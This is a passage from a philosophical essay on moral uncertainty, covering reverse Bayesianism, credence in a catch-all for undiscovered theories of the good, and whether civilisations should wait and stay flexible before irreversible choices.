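The reader's credence that pleasure is the only thing good for humans could be much higher than the 0.09 for hedonism. The last column assumes that the new theory does not change the 0.3. If the theory explained for the first time why very different minds would agree, the reader might raise the 0.3 to 0.4. Hedonism's figure would then rise to 0.12, even without a new argument for pleasure.

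The ratios among the four old views have not changed, so hedonism is still twice as likely as the suffering-focused views. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a general rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, that the relative probabilities of old possibilities should stay the same when people become aware of new ones. The ratio of hedonism to the catch-all did change, from 3:4 to 1:1. The rule permits this, at least as Steele and Stefánsson state it, because they don't apply it to negative propositions such as "none of the above".

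The rule doesn't determine how much credence a new theory should get or where that credence should come from. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) stress that the rule leaves the revised probabilities partly open, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. Our reader could, for instance, also have preserved the ratios by reducing every old credence by a tenth, which would give hedonism 0.27, the suffering-focused views 0.135, and the catch-all 0.36.

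Sometimes the ratios ought to change. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, your partner tells you she must work late, and then you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair less likely than before, relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends, because a party would also explain the evidence for an affair.

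A new theory of the good could do this to hedonism. Suppose it says that what is good is a certain kind of order in experience, which pleasure usually accompanies and pain usually disrupts. People who thought they could feel the goodness of pleasure may have been feeling the order. That would weaken the main argument for hedonism, and the similar argument that suffering is evidently bad, but preference utilitarianism never relied on either. The reader might then settle on these figures:

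- hedonism 0.20
- suffering-focused views 0.10
- preference utilitarianism 0.05
- pluralism 0.10
- the new theory 0.20
- catch-all 0.35

Hedonism is still twice as likely as the suffering-focused views, because the new theory counts equally against both. This fits Steele and Stefánsson's suggestion that the ratio between two old views should stay fixed when the new idea is irrelevant to the comparison between them. But hedonism is now only four times as likely as preference utilitarianism, down from six.

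The ratios can change even without a new theory. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's film will be a thriller or a comedy, and you realize for the first time that its language might be easy or difficult. You know that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and you associate simple language with thrillers, so you become more confident that it will be a thriller. Similarly, someone who has always found hedonism attractive may never have asked whether a billion copies of one perfect hour would be better than a varied world. When she does ask, she may decide that hedonism gives the wrong answer and become more confident of pluralism, a theory she already knew.

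Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can say that such a person learns in two stages. She first becomes aware of the question, which doesn't change the ratios, and then changes her mind about the answer. Steele and Stefánsson find the second stage mysterious, because nothing happens between the two stages that could justify the change of mind. The two-stage account is sometimes accurate for readers of philosophy, who may hear of a theory years before they see what is wrong with its rivals. But that doesn't make the rule good advice, because the reader wants to know what to believe after both stages.

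### Is the catch-all a way of avoiding the question?

One reader of Dai's comment complained that he still needed a prior, and that it was a poor strategy to treat every idea humans have invented to feel good about themselves as plausible. The complaint seems even more apt for an idea that nobody has invented. A person who gives 0.40 to the catch-all has no theory to defend with that credence. If someone produces a good argument against hedonism, he can move more credence to the catch-all. Nobody can argue against a view without content, so his credence in the catch-all could keep growing without his learning anything about the good.

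It is true that the catch-all can be abused in this way, but a credence in it still commits a person to certain expectations. He should expect serious new candidates to turn up if people keep looking, and he should lower the figure if they don't. Suppose that if there is an undiscovered answer, each century of careful searching has a 20% chance of finding it. After five centuries without success, the catch-all should have fallen from 0.40 to

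(0.8^5 × 0.40) / (0.8^5 × 0.40 + 0.60) ≈ 0.18.

Someone whose catch-all would stay at 0.40 through all of this is either avoiding the question or thinks humans cannot find the answer. If he thinks they cannot, he ought to say why.

He also takes a position on the named views. In our example, he considers hedonism three times as likely as pluralism, and a pluralist can dispute that without mentioning the catch-all. He could instead divide the missing 0.40 among the named views, which would raise hedonism to 0.50. But that would require certainty that philosophers have already described the right answer, and nothing in the history of the subject supports that certainty.

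### Keeping options open

A person who is unsure which of two roads leads home can wait at the junction until someone comes by to ask. A large catch-all gives a civilisation a similar reason to wait before it does anything permanent. Suppose it could turn its galaxy into hedonium today. Let the result be worth 1 if hedonism is correct and 0 if it isn't, so that the expected value is 0.30. Waiting would use up 5% of the galaxy's resources and bring a 10% chance of discovering the true account. If the civilisation learned nothing, it would go ahead with hedonium. The expected value of waiting is

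0.95 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.35,

which is better. Waiting would be worth the cost as long as the chance of discovering the answer was above about 2.3%. The calculation assumes that a civilisation which learns the truth will act on it, and that we can measure success on every theory by the same scale from 0 to 1. Both assumptions are generous.

Williams gives similar advice for societies today. People often deal with moral uncertainty by hedging, as when someone who is unsure whether animals matter stops eating them. But many issues carry serious risks in both directions. A country may be fighting too many wars or failing to rescue people from tyrants, and money spent on one danger is not available for another. Nor can people hedge against a mistake they have not thought of. Williams therefore recommends that societies try to make intellectual progress quickly, so that they notice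 their mistakes sooner, and stay flexible enough to correct them.

One of Williams's examples of inflexibility is a town that people can cross only by car, which would need almost complete rebuilding if driving private cars turned out to be wrong. Another is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been mistaken. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

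The catch-all doesn't help with decisions that can't wait, such as when a doctor with one bed and two patients has to choose tonight. An undescribed good might favour either patient, and since she has no reason to think it favours one more than the other, it doesn't affect her decision. She weighs only the named views, in their existing proportions, which in our example means treating hedonism as 50% likely, suffering-focused views as 25%, pluralism as about 17% and preference utilitarianism as about 8%.

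Waiting also favours some candidates over others. For a hedonist, very little is lost if a galaxy fills with bliss a thousand years late. For someone who gives priority to suffering, no later discovery can make up for a thousand years of avoidable agony. She may also object that keeping options open usually means making sure that civilisation survives and grows, which leaves open the possibility of suffering on a much larger scale.

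Faster progress has the same problem. Williams would consider measures such as less privacy, more austere lives, and a medical system that focuses on keeping people productive rather than on prolonging the lives of the old and easing their suffering, if they worked. He admits that such extreme measures might later need reversing. On a suffering-focused view, neglecting the pain of the dying in order to look for moral catastrophes would itself be a moral catastrophe.

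It is also hard to know what kind of research to pay for. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson observe that people can't control which possibilities they are unaware of, and that becoming aware of a new one always comes as a surprise. A civilisation can support philosophers in general, or create minds with new kinds of experience, but it can't direct anyone towards a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

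Flexibility can also make it easier to give up something right. The amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 is as hard to repeal as any other, and few people would want it to expire every twenty years. Williams's advice works best for a society that is more likely to correct its mistakes than to abandon its successes. To judge whether ours is one, we need some idea of what counts as a success, and a person with most of her credence in the catch-all has very little idea of that.
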